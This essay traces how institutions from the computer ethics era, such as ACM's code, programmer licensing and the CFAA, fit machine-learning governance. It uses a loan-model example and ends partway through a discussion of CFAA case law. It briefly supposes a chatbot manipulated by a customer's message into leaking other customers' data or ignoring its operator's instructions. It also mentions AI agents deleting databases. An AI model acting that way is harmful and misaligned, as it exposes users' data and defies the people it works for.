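# Which institutions from the computer ethics era carried over into AI governance

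## What the computer ethics era built, and what it assumed about software

Computer ethics is the study of how computers affect people and of the rules that should govern their design and use. AI governance is newer and broader. It includes the laws, standards, committees and company policies through which governments and firms try to control artificial intelligence, especially machine learning, the technique of fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Many of its tools date from the computer ethics era, from about 1966 to 1999, when societies built professional codes, computer crime laws, research review boards, data protection offices, standards committees, security certificates and public catalogues of software flaws. Lawmakers, courts and companies now use these tools when a machine learning system causes trouble. The tools fit unevenly, mostly because the people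 who made them had particular assumptions about software.

### How the institutions came about

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, had raised many of the ethical questions about computers by 1950, but few people followed up. *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) dates the revival to the mid-1960s and attributes it to public fears about crime and privacy. Thieves had begun to use computers to rob banks, and "big-brother" government agencies could now hold computerised files on whole populations. Donn Parker, who wrote about cases of computer crime, went on to lead the committee that drafted a code of ethics for computing professionals.

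Faulty software added to the worry as computers moved into dangerous places. The operators at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, had trained on a computer simulator. Its programmers had not allowed for several independent faults at once, which is what the operators faced in the accident. A few years later, some Milwaukee teenagers calling themselves the 414s used home computers to get into a New York hospital, a California bank and a government nuclear weapons laboratory. The philosopher Moor (1985) used both cases in *What Is Computer Ethics?* to show how much a computer does out of sight.

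The institutions arrived over about thirty years:

- 1966, professional codes: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines for its members' conduct.
- 1970, data protection law: the German state of Hesse passed the first such statute and appointed a commissioner to oversee it.
- 1974, research review: the US Congress required institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve research on people before it starts. Federal agencies adopted a shared version of the requirement, the Common Rule, in 1991.
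- 1983, security certification: the US Department of Defense published criteria for grading how far a computer system could keep secrets.
- 1986, computer crime law: Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against break-ins.
- 1987, standards committees: the international standards bodies ISO and IEC merged their computing committees, and ISO published its first quality-management standards.
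- 1988, flaw reporting: after a self-copying program disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, the Defense Department funded a centre to collect reports of security flaws. The first public catalogue of flaws followed in 1999.

Unlike the others, the review boards arose from abuses in medical research. They reached computing only because a study of stored records about people can count as a study of people. Bynum's account, in which America and Europe had both privacy laws and computer crime laws by the mid-1970s, is about right for privacy, but US computer crime laws came later. Florida passed the first state statute in 1978, and Congress did not pass one until the mid-1980s.

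### Computer ethics becomes a field

In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that cases in the course often became harder when a computer was involved, and that some would not have existed without one. Maner proposed a new branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". A colleague, Deborah Johnson, argued that computers create no new moral problems and only give old ones a new twist, a view Johnson repeated in 1985 in *Computer Ethics*, the field's first major textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* traces a long "uniqueness debate" to their conversations. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, thinks Johnson was probably the first to use the name "computer ethics", in a 1978 paper, and that concern about professional conduct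 came before the philosophy.

Moor's article appeared in the same year as the textbook. Its central idea is the policy vacuum. Computers let people do things that nobody could do before, and there is either no policy on whether they should or only policies that seem inadequate. Moor attributes this to "logical malleability", meaning that a computer can do anything that someone can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them, so there is no natural end to the new choices. Wrongdoing that involves a computer does not always create a policy vacuum. For example, theft law already covers stealing a computer from an office.

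Filling a policy vacuum usually requires clearing up a conceptual muddle first. Moor's example is a policy to protect programs, which is harder to write than it sounds. People must decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, a process, which patents cover, or an algorithm that nobody owns. Their answer partly determines the facts, such as when two programs count as the same one. Johnson was sceptical that computer-ethical issues are unique, but later called Moor's article "seminal" in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*.

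AI governance mostly falls under the second half of Moor's definition, where policies exist but seem inadequate. Here the uniqueness debate has a practical version, which is whether machine learning only gives old problems a new twist, so that the old institutions should be adequate with some adjustment, or creates new problems, so that new institutions have to be built.

A 2021 comparison of the computer ethics and AI ethics literatures found that their topics were largely the same, including privacy and data protection, security, accountability, and the effects of technology on work and society. The ownership of software and data was an exception, having lost its prominence or moved to other debates. AI ethicists rely more on lists of principles, as medical ethics does, than on the arguments from duty, consequences and character that computer ethicists used. They also look to legislation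 and regulators, where computer ethicists had hoped for a great deal from professionalism. Industry, the media and policymakers joined what had been an academic discussion, and the old doubt about whether the field needed to exist disappeared. These are differences of emphasis, because the line between the two literatures is a matter of degree. The comparison also covers only what people wrote about, and privacy could remain a concern for fifty years even if the software that threatened it changed completely.

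### One loan, two programs

Suppose a lender's credit committee decides that nobody earning under $40,000 qualifies for a loan. The rule goes into the specification, a document written beforehand that states what the program must and must not do. A programmer turns the rule into one line of code: if income is below 40,000, refuse. When someone who earns $38,000 applies, the program refuses the loan.

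The committee decided on the rule, and its minutes record the date. Anyone with access can read the rule in both the minutes and the code. If the committee raises the threshold to $42,000, the change affects only applicants who earn at least $40,000 but less than $42,000. The lender can print a list of their names before the new version goes live.

Now send the same application to a lender that uses machine learning. This lender has kept 100,000 old applications along with the decision that a loan officer made on each. Engineers turn every application into a row of, say, forty numbers: income, debts, years in the current job and so on. A simple model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products,

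s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀,

then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights start at arbitrary values. A fitting procedure compares the scores with the officers' recorded decisions, nudges each weight in whichever direction shrinks the total mismatch, and repeats until the mismatch stops shrinking. The lender approves any application that scores 0.5 or more. For this applicant s comes to −0.16 and p to 0.46, so the answer is no. That refusal is learned behaviour: it happens because of parameters that a procedure fitted to data, and no person wrote a rule for it.

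It is now harder to say who decided to refuse a loan. Engineers picked the inputs and the measure of mismatch, a manager picked the cut-off, and many loan officers made the 100,000 past decisions used to train the model. None of them decided that a person with this income and these debts should be refused. The lender is still responsible for choosing to use the model, which may be enough for many legal purposes, but no one had a reason in mind for refusing this applicant.

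The reason for a refusal may also be partly accidental, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how one model can deny a loan that an equally accurate one would approve. Emily Black and colleagues called this a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022. It matters legally in the United States, where statutes such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to justify a refusal. Drawing on Black's work, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a bank may struggle to explain why it needed the model that refused.

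How often similarly accurate models disagree about a person has to be measured, and the worry can go beyond the evidence. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Similarly accurate models agreed about individuals substantially more often than worst-case theory guarantees. Where the models still disagreed, they found it effective to give each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender could similarly approve everyone whom at least one good model would approve, though this would presumably lead to more defaults.

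The rule is hard to read. With forty weights, an analyst can at least see which inputs lowered the score. A large neural network has millions of weights or more, and no single one corresponds to a reason. The outputs alone don't show which inputs a model relied on either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models whose predictions matched on every data point, so an auditor who saw only the decisions could not have told them apart. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

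The two lenders differ most in updating. When the second lender adds a year of new applications and refits its model, accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses these figures to explain churn, the share of cases on which the old and new models disagree. If the new model corrects some of the old one's mistakes and makes no new ones, churn is 1%. If the two models make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on every case that either gets wrong, so churn is 10% plus 9%, or 19%. Among 10,000 applicants, an improvement of one percentage point may therefore change between 100 and 1,900 decisions.

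The lender can get some warning of which decisions an update will change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that if engineers train several near-equivalent models at the start, the cases on which those models disagree often include most of the cases that a later update flips. They also proved an upper bound on expected churn, which gets lower as the training procedure becomes less sensitive to any one record. These results are useful, but they give the lender only a forecast, whereas the first lender had a list of names.

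### Four assumptions

The institutions of 1966 to 1999 grew up around software like the first lender's. They shared four assumptions, though each leaned harder on some than on others:

1. A person intended each act of the program. Crime law depends on this most, because a prosecutor must prove a state of mind.
2. A specification says what is correct. A certifier compares the product with a document.
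3. The system stays the same between releases. A certificate for one version is worth having because that version will behave tomorrow as it did in the laboratory.
4. Investigators can trace harm to an identifiable person or record. Data protection law and research review both start from records about someone in particular.

Written software never fully met these assumptions, and Moor knew it. Like a builder, a programmer must settle things that even detailed plans leave open. American Airlines' reservation program, SABRE, sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available, and a rival airline, Braniff, sued. The gap in the simulator at Three Mile Island may not even have been a conscious choice. Moor also pointed to the 1976 computer proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took more than a thousand hours of machine time and could not be checked in full by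 hand.

The institutions could rely on a weaker assumption, that an investigator who looked hard enough would find the faulty line of code, or the place where one was missing, and a programmer could fix it. After the accident, programmers rewrote the simulator to cover the missing case. The second lender has no such line to fix. It can change the data, refit the model and check again, but this may reverse decisions about people who never complained.

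Without a specification, testers rely on evaluation, which means testing what a trained model does because no document predicts it. An evaluation covers only the cases that someone thought to try. Computer ethics had already explored a similar idea. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) considered computers as "full-fledged decision makers" on human welfare and argued for assessing them empirically.

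The assumption about releases holds up better than the others. A model with frozen weights is as constant as any program. Problems arise when the owner refits it, or when the applicants change and the old weights no longer suit them. Inflation makes a $40,000 threshold outdated in much the same way, though everyone can see that happening.

Tracing harm was already difficult in 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Many hands build each system, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership but disclaim liability in their terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning heightens these barriers. A bug, for example, is a departure from what the program should have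 done, but the second lender has no document that says whether this applicant should have had the loan.

A 2023 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog uses the computer ethicists' term "responsibility gap" for the difficulty of deciding whether responsibility lies with the institution that deploys such a system or the engineers who made it. AI agents are systems that use a model to take actions on computers to finish a task. They widen the gap because they act rather than only produce scores, as a loan model does. Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe an "accountability vacuum" around agents that already delete databases and advise patients.

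### Four outcomes

An institution from the computer ethics era can be reused for machine learning unchanged, amended, or copied into a new body, or it can fail to transfer. The first three count as carrying over, and the refused loan can illustrate all four. US lenders must already explain a refusal to the applicant. If regulators apply that rule unchanged to a learned model, they have reused it. If Congress rewrites it to say what counts as an explanation when a model produced the score, Congress has amended it. If a bank sets up a committee to approve new models, with the membership and procedures of an IRB but no legal connection to one, the bank has copied an old institution into a new body. A scheme that certifies programs against a full specification does not transfer, because the second lender's model has no such specification. Unless somebody supplies a substitute, the scheme can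 certify only written software.

One institution can have several of these outcomes at once, in different countries or for different parts of its work. An institution carries over if it is used, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a regulator can require every learned model in the country to meet the duty to explain a refusal, and applicants can still learn very little from the explanations.

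## Professional codes and the licensing of programmers

The engineers who fitted the loan model may belong to a professional society, in which case they have agreed to follow its professional code, the rules of conduct it sets for members. A code governs people, not products, so it can work without a specification. One might therefore expect it to carry over to machine learning more easily than most institutions of its era, and to a degree it did. ACM amended its code in 2018, and it now covers the loan engineers' situation quite directly. But a society can punish only its own members, and a programmer who loses ACM membership can keep programming. The obvious remedy is to require programmers to hold a licence. US engineering boards tried a version of that and withdrew the exam in 2019.

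### How a code works

A code's effect depends on whom it binds, what duty it states, who hears complaints and what the penalty is. Medicine is strong on all four. Doctors owe a duty to their patients, and a medical board hears complaints and can take away a doctor's right to practise. Other occupations wanted something similar. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that professional associations have historically used codes to establish their status as professions, or to regulate their members and so convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. Regulating members required a way to deter bad conduct, and associations usually relied on a code and an ethics review board.

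ACM has both. Suppose the applicant who earns $38,000 learns that nobody has rechecked the lender's model for two years, and that the engineer in charge is an ACM member. Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022, the applicant can submit a form naming the provision the engineer broke and giving the facts. Complaints should normally arrive within 180 days of the violation, although the chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics may accept later ones. The chair decides whether the complaint is in scope. If it is, ACM may offer the engineer a remedy straight away or start a preliminary inquiry with interviews and documents, which it tries to finish within six months.

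The chair then decides whether the engineer broke the code and, if so, recommends a penalty. An engineer who disagrees can have a hearing before ACM's governing Council or, if the chair offers this option, before a panel of three Council members. The full Council votes by secret ballot on whether the violation more likely than not occurred, and then on the penalty. Each decision requires the votes of three-fourths of all Council members. The engineer can appeal to ACM's president, whose decision is final.

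The possible penalties include a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, suspension, a ban on publishing with ACM, and expulsion. None of them stops the engineer from working or the model from rejecting the applicant. Serious harm from software often leads to a lawsuit or a government investigation, and the chair and ACM's chief executive can decline a complaint that is already the subject of either.

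### From specifications to the public good

ACM's archive lists guidelines from 1966, a *Code of Professional Conduct* from 1972, and a *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in versions from 1992 and 2018. Some histories date the first full code to 1973.

ACM's Council adopted the guidelines on 11 November 1966. They covered members' conduct towards the public, employers and clients, and other professionals. The 1972 code was more like law and borrowed its layout from the American lawyers' code, with broad canons at the top, ethical considerations beneath them, and disciplinary rules that members could be punished for breaking.

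*Codes of Ethics*, an appendix to a 1997 computing textbook, summarises the canons. Members were to accept only assignments they could reasonably expect to complete to the "requirements or specifications". They were also to strive for systems that performed their intended functions and satisfied the employer's or client's operational needs. Another canon covered public welfare and privacy, but much of the conduct expected of a responsible programmer was building what the specifications described.

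*Making a Positive Impact*, a Communications of the ACM article by the people who later revised the code, reports that in 1992 ACM replaced specific rules, which new technology might make outdated, with broad aspirations, and moved from monitoring members to educating them. Loui's encyclopedia article *Association for Computing Machinery* similarly describes the 1992 code as an effort to educate professionals about their responsibilities instead of regulating them.

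ACM's 1992 code consists of 24 promises, grouped under openings such as "As an ACM member I will". It described adherence as "largely a voluntary matter", though ACM could expel members for gross misconduct. The code still gave specifications a central place, since principle 3.4 required leaders to make sure that a system's requirements included the needs of the people it would affect, and that the system was later validated against those requirements.

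Under the 1992 text, a member who objected to an assignment could ask for a change, but if the employer refused, contract or law might still require them to do the work. The guidance left the final decision to the member's ethical judgment and held the member responsible either way.

Programmers had other codes to choose from. The Data Processing Management Association (DPMA), a society for people who ran corporate computing departments, had a code that listed members' obligations to management first and to society third. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a much larger engineering society, had an older code, also summarised in *Codes of Ethics*. Under it, members were to protect public safety, health and welfare, "speak out against abuses", and be honest about claims and estimates drawn from data. The last of these is also good advice for anyone reporting a model's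 accuracy.

ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society began work on a joint code for software engineers in 1994 and completed it in 1999. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* puts the public interest first and is more specific than ACM's general code. Under one clause, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. This clause assumes that software is written to a specification. The engineers behind the loan model can run tests and form some view about safety. They could treat an accuracy target as the specification, but equally accurate models can refuse loans to different people.

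### What the 2018 revision did about machine learning

ACM published a first draft of its revised code in December 2016 and adopted the final text on 22 June 2018. Its ethics committee had often received questions about applying the 1992 code, and in the few years before the revision many concerned AI, machine learning and robotics.

The drafters gave their reasons in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, alongside the second draft. They wanted to remind programmers that what emerges from their code matters as well as the code, and had in mind "algorithms that emerge from machine learning rather than directly from algorithm designers", which is close to a definition of learned behaviour.

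Some members wanted separate principles for AI. The drafters refused because they thought duties for any particular technology could be derived from the general ones. Their example was principle 2.5, under which people working in AI should analyse the possible effects of self-modifying code in advance. They also pointed out that supporting materials are much easier to change than a code. Commenters on the second draft complained again that it did not address learning systems. The drafters agreed but, as they explained in *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM, they still preferred wording that would cover such systems without naming them. They rewrote the guidance on honesty so that it would apply to technologies whose workings even their developers cannot see.

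Principle 2.5 of ACM's 2018 code kept its 1992 heading, which requires professionals to evaluate computer systems and their impacts thoroughly, including the risks. The 2018 text adds that they should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the system needs frequent reassessment as it "evolves in use, or it should not be deployed".

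Under the 1992 principle, a professional could evaluate a system, report honestly and move on. The 2018 wording no longer assumes that a system stays the same between releases, and it does not rely on a specification to define risk. The lender would have to check each refitted model for reversed decisions, and check the old model again if the applicants had changed.

However, the wording does not define "frequent" or specify how accurate a prediction must be to count as reliable. On a strict reading, developers can reliably predict the risks of hardly any large model, so nearly all need constant reassessment. On a loose reading, a yearly review would be enough. The professional has to choose between these readings, usually while working for an employer who prefers the loose one.

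The 2018 code made other changes in the same direction. It no longer has a principle asking leaders to validate a system against its requirements, and it mentions validation only in a list of stages at which they should consider the public good. The introduction describes a system that meets its requirement but fails ethically, a book-reading app that can enlarge text for people with poor eyesight but gives the instructions in a tiny font. The code also dropped the passage about contracts obliging members to go ahead with an assignment. Members must now judge whether one is advisable before they accept it, and their ethical judgment remains the final guide.

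ACM also widened the code's audience. The promises of "an ACM member" became things that "a computing professional should" do, and the drafters meant "computing professional" to include students, managers and teachers. They chose "should" deliberately, because someone with two absolute duties that conflict will break the code whatever they do. In the third draft, "should" appeared 76 times and "must" only three. This is sensible as ethics, but it makes the code harder to enforce, because an engineer who skipped a reassessment can always argue that another principle mattered more.

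ACM's archive still marked the 2018 version of its code as current in November 2025. IEEE revised its code in 2020, and members now also commit to protecting the privacy of others and improving public understanding of emerging technologies, "including intelligent systems". This duty to explain AI to the public is much milder than ACM's demand to reassess a system or keep it off the market.

### What ACM punishes

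The 1992 code had only one penalty, expulsion, which was too severe for most offences. The graded penalties introduced with the 2018 revision were meant to make enforcement more practical, and ACM does enforce the code. In *Upholding ACM's principles* (Communications of the ACM, 2021), the society announced that it had revoked a researcher's membership after repeated violations. It also banned the researcher from its conferences and, Communications of the ACM reported, from publishing in its journals and proceedings until 2036.

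That case arose in academic publishing, as do most of the cases outsiders can see. According to Communications of the ACM, three sets of policies can lead to sanctions: the code, the rules on publications, and the rules on harassment at events. ACM keeps cases under the code as confidential as it can, so it is hard to know how often, if ever, it has disciplined anyone over harmful software.

ACM's publication cases are better documented. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 complaints from the 2017 to 2025 fiscal years. ACM dismissed 95 of them, had yet to resolve 98, and found a violation in 115 of the remaining 183. Of the 82 complaints in 2025, 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism.

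Some of these cases involve machine learning. In one, undergraduates used generative tools to list citations for a conference paper and never checked that the citations were valid. The conference rejected the paper, and ACM barred the professor who had failed to supervise them from contributing to its venues for a year. The code's approach works quite well for AI here because there is a rule against false citations, an identifiable person with a duty to check, and a penalty that matters to an academic. The same penalty would matter much less to a bank engineer who never publishes.

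### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code could still work without penalties if it changed people's decisions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in 2018 by adapting an earlier experiment from behavioural ethics. They gave participants eleven short scenarios in which a software developer faces an ethical choice, told one group to consider the ACM code when answering, and compared its answers with those of a control group. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) reports that the participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and that the experimenters found no evidence that the code influenced their decisions.

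With 168 people, an experiment like this could miss a small effect. People responding to written scenarios also have no deadline or manager, so the result might not hold in an office, though it is not obvious why pressure would make a code more effective. The experiment also tested a brief reminder rather than years of teaching. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, concludes from the study that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions, but scenarios can't establish that.

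Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work, which found that the mere existence of a code has no detectable effect. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. If that is right, the null result with the ACM code is unsurprising, because the participants had no reason to think that anyone would enforce it.

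Corrêa and colleagues also describe interviews at three Finnish startups in healthcare, which the interviewers chose because they expected ethics to get more attention in that field. Developers regarded transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it, and they had no plans for unexpected behaviour resulting from machine learning. When asked about responsibility, one interviewee answered, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Three startups are a small sample, but principle 2.5 could plausibly be overlooked in companies like these.

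### The comparison with medicine

By 2019 the ACM code had been joined by AI principles from at least 84 public and private initiatives. Reviewers found that many of these had converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Mittelstadt argues that this resemblance gives the AI principles unearned credibility, because medicine has institutions that turn principles into conduct, while AI developers adopted the principles without such institutions.

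Part of Mittelstadt's argument is that doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, the patient's health. Doctors also have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The lender's engineers work for a company that owes its main duty to shareholders, and the applicant is not even their customer. Mittelstadt thinks this makes ethical decisions in AI a competition between interests, whereas in medicine they can be cooperative.

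Hospitals have budgets and drug companies want profits, but Mittelstadt calls this similarity to AI development superficial, because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to those pressures. This seems right, but it makes the shared aim look more like a product of medicine's regulation than a separate advantage.

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it revised its standards after disasters, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi doctors' experiments. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common tradition. Mittelstadt adds a difficulty specific to learned behaviour. Developers cannot reliably predict what their choices will lead to and may never meet the people affected, which makes it hard to write a standard for the good developer.

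Principles also have to be turned into decisions. Everyone can agree that a loan model should be fair, but people with different politics mean different things by fairness, and they find this out only when an engineer has to write down a formula. Medicine has review committees, precedents and accepted practice for settling such questions. AI had some methods for bringing values into design, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to drop them when they cost money.

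Accountability is the last and best supported of Mittelstadt's four differences. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit as well as a medical board, but a programmer expelled from ACM or IEEE can still work. The meta-analysis also supports this difference.

Companies had also begun to set up their own ethics boards, and Mittelstadt wanted AI ethics to address organisations and business models as well as individuals. Codes focus attention on the unethical programmer, but a company may make a bad product without anyone breaking a rule.

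### What codes are still good for

There is still a case for codes, though a more modest one than professional societies used to make. Their most established use is in teaching. ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society recommended in 2001 that computer science degrees include ethics in the context of professional practice. Universities did not have to comply, but Loui notes that the recommendations influenced what they taught. A student who has worked through principle 2.5 at least knows that a trained model needs checking after release. A one-off experiment with scenarios can't show whether this changes what the student does ten years later.

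A code can also help staff who refuse work. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, told Xconomy (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018) that programmers and company leaders should ask whether they ought to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that the code's answer is no, "a thousand times". The joint software engineering code was meant to define what it is improper to ask of an engineer, which lets an employee object to a request without making the matter personal. ACM members also have a duty to report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

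This support is moral, not legal, so a code can't save anyone's job. Mittelstadt takes some hope from the 2018 protests at Google, when the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its employees, but notes that acting in the public interest often requires great personal sacrifice. Google's employees had numbers and publicity, but an engineer who objects alone to how a lender updates its loan model has neither, and the lender can give the work to a colleague.

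The public can also use a code to judge conduct. The 2018 drafters listed this among the uses of the earlier version, along with teaching and help with decisions and legal issues. After an AI failure, a journalist or a lawyer can compare what a company did with what the profession had declared to be normal care. The requirement to reassess unpredictable systems or keep them off the market is unusually helpful for this because it is on the public record and predates most of the systems it might apply to. It is still only evidence of good practice, and a court is free to ignore it.

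### Why programmers never needed a licence

Licensing would have given codes the force they lacked, because the state issues licences and can forbid people to practise without one. A certificate is weaker because it only shows that the holder has passed some test, and employers can ignore it.

Certification in computing began in 1962, when DPMA first offered an exam for its Certificate in Data Processing. In the 1970s it handed the certificate over to a new body, the Institute for Certification of Computer Professionals. The certificate was voluntary. Employers were short of programmers for most of this period, and few insisted on it.

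Texas went further in June 1998, when its Board of Professional Engineers became the first in the United States to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering in which it would issue licences. Most people who write software still did not need a licence, because most states let companies employ unlicensed engineers to work on the companies' own products.

In May 1999, ACM's Council came out against licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and would do little to improve software quality and reliability. The field had not yet agreed on a body of knowledge that, once mastered, would make an engineer's software dependable. The existing engineering exams also tested subjects that most programmers had never studied and did not need. A licence could therefore make the public trust software more than it deserved. John White and Barbara Simons defended this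 position in ACM's magazine in 2002.

The IEEE's Computer Society disagreed and helped create a US licensing exam in software engineering. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which runs the exams for state boards, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the council withdrew it after April 2019. Demand was probably low partly because very few jobs required the licence.

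That same year Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He argued that society licenses doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to augment or replace them, so the risk has moved to an unlicensed occupation. Corrêa and colleagues also want more regulation of the profession, and ask how the law can impose standards when there is no recognised profession to impose them on.

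ACM's objection looks stronger for machine learning than it did for hand-written software. If experts could not agree in 1999 on what a competent programmer must know, they will find it harder to agree on what makes someone competent to train a model whose behaviour they can't predict. But the objection may demand too much, since doctors can't predict how every patient will respond either. A medical licence shows that a doctor knows the accepted methods, and a board can punish a doctor who ignores them. An exam for machine learning engineers could cover testing on data the model has not seen, comparing an update with the old model, and documenting where the data came from. The profession would first have to agree on a standard of care, and principle 2.5 provides only a sentence or two of one.

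### Licensing the model instead

Interest in licensing returned in the 2020s, but most of it has been about AI models rather than programmers. In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them.

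In 2026 the US government began to control the release of some AI models in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

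Regulators have good reasons to license models. Nobody wrote the behaviour they worry about, so they probably learn more by testing a model than by examining its engineers. Licensing models also puts the burden on the company, which has the money and decides whether to release the model. This partly answers Mittelstadt's call for ethics to move from individuals to organisations.

Approving AI models instead of licensing the engineers who build them changes who is responsible. A licensed engineer who approves a bridge puts a personal seal on the drawings and can lose the right to practise if the work was negligent. The engineer therefore has a reason to refuse unsafe work, and the employer must take the refusal seriously because any replacement would also need a licence and face the same risk. When a company applies for approval of a model and an agency tests it, no engineer has to sign off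 personally, so one who thinks the model is unsafe has no seal to withhold. If the model later causes harm, the company can point to the government's approval, and the agency can reply that it tested only what the company gave it.

Aviation regulators certify aircraft designs and also license the mechanics who repair the planes and sign for the work by name. The administration has released little about how its 2026 approvals work, but nothing it has made public requires a named engineer to vouch for a model.

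## Computer crime law and the people who attack or test models

Unlike professional codes, which bind only the people who join, computer crime law applies to everyone, including a stranger who wants to steal the lender's loan model. For this kind of theft, the law carried over to machine learning almost unchanged. Someone who breaks into the lender's computers and copies the model commits the same offence as someone who breaks in and copies the payroll.

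The law is much less clear about people who never break in. Suppose the lender puts a language model chatbot on its website, and a customer's message gets it to reveal other customers' details or ignore the lender's instructions. Most computer crime laws depend on authorisation, meaning permission to use a computer or part of it, and the lender has invited the customer to type anything.

### Why theft and trespass law did not fit

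Theft law mostly punished people for taking property from its owner, but someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. Trespass and burglary required a person to enter a place, but a hacker could break into a computer from home by modem. Prosecutors still tried to apply the old offences. In 1977 Virginia's highest court overturned the larceny conviction of Charles Lund, a graduate student who had used a university computer without permission, because the statute covered "goods and chattels" and this did not include computer time. In Britain, prosecutors charged Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold with forgery for using other people's passwords to get into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service. The House of Lords rejected that theory in 1988.

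Donn Parker, who had led the drafting of ACM's code, spent the 1970s at the Stanford Research Institute collecting hundreds of cases of computer abuse. Many came from newspapers, so they were a poor guide to how common such crimes were, but they gave legislators examples. Florida passed its 1978 computer crime law after employees at a dog track near Miami used its computer to print fake winning tickets.

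Congress followed with a narrow statute in October 1984 and the CFAA in October 1986. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Congress had in mind the "technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". At first, the provision that prosecutors now use most protected only certain financial information. Later amendments extended it to any information on any computer that connects to the internet, at a minimum. The UK passed its *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to secure computer material against "unauthorised access or modification". The central wrong in all these laws is access without permission, whether or not the owner loses anything.

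### What a prosecutor has to prove

The current text of the CFAA, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, contains several offences. The main one punishes a person who deliberately gets into a computer without permission, or who "exceeds authorized access" to it, and obtains information that way. Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to download the lender's model. The prosecutor would have to prove four things:

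- **Access.** The intruder entered the system. Login records and network addresses usually show this.
- **Authorisation.** The intruder had no permission to enter, or had permission for one part and went into another. The lender's own list of accounts and privileges is the best evidence.
- **Intent.** Getting in was the intruder's conscious objective. The prosecutor doesn't have to show a wish to cause harm, and a good motive is no defence.
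- **Information.** The intruder obtained some. Looking at it is probably enough.

A separate offence covers anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. Loss is separate and covers reasonable costs such as investigating the break-in and restoring files. It matters most in civil cases, because a victim can usually sue under the CFAA only after losing at least $5,000 within a year.

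Under the CFAA, a first offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender did it for profit or the information was worth more than $5,000. People cannot sue under it for negligent software design, so if the lender's chatbot leaks customers' data because engineers built it badly, those customers cannot use the law against the lender.

### The police sergeant and the licence plate

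For years federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Some thought that a person with valid access could commit the offence by using it for a forbidden purpose, usually by breaking a workplace policy or a website's terms of service. Others required the person to get past a technical barrier.

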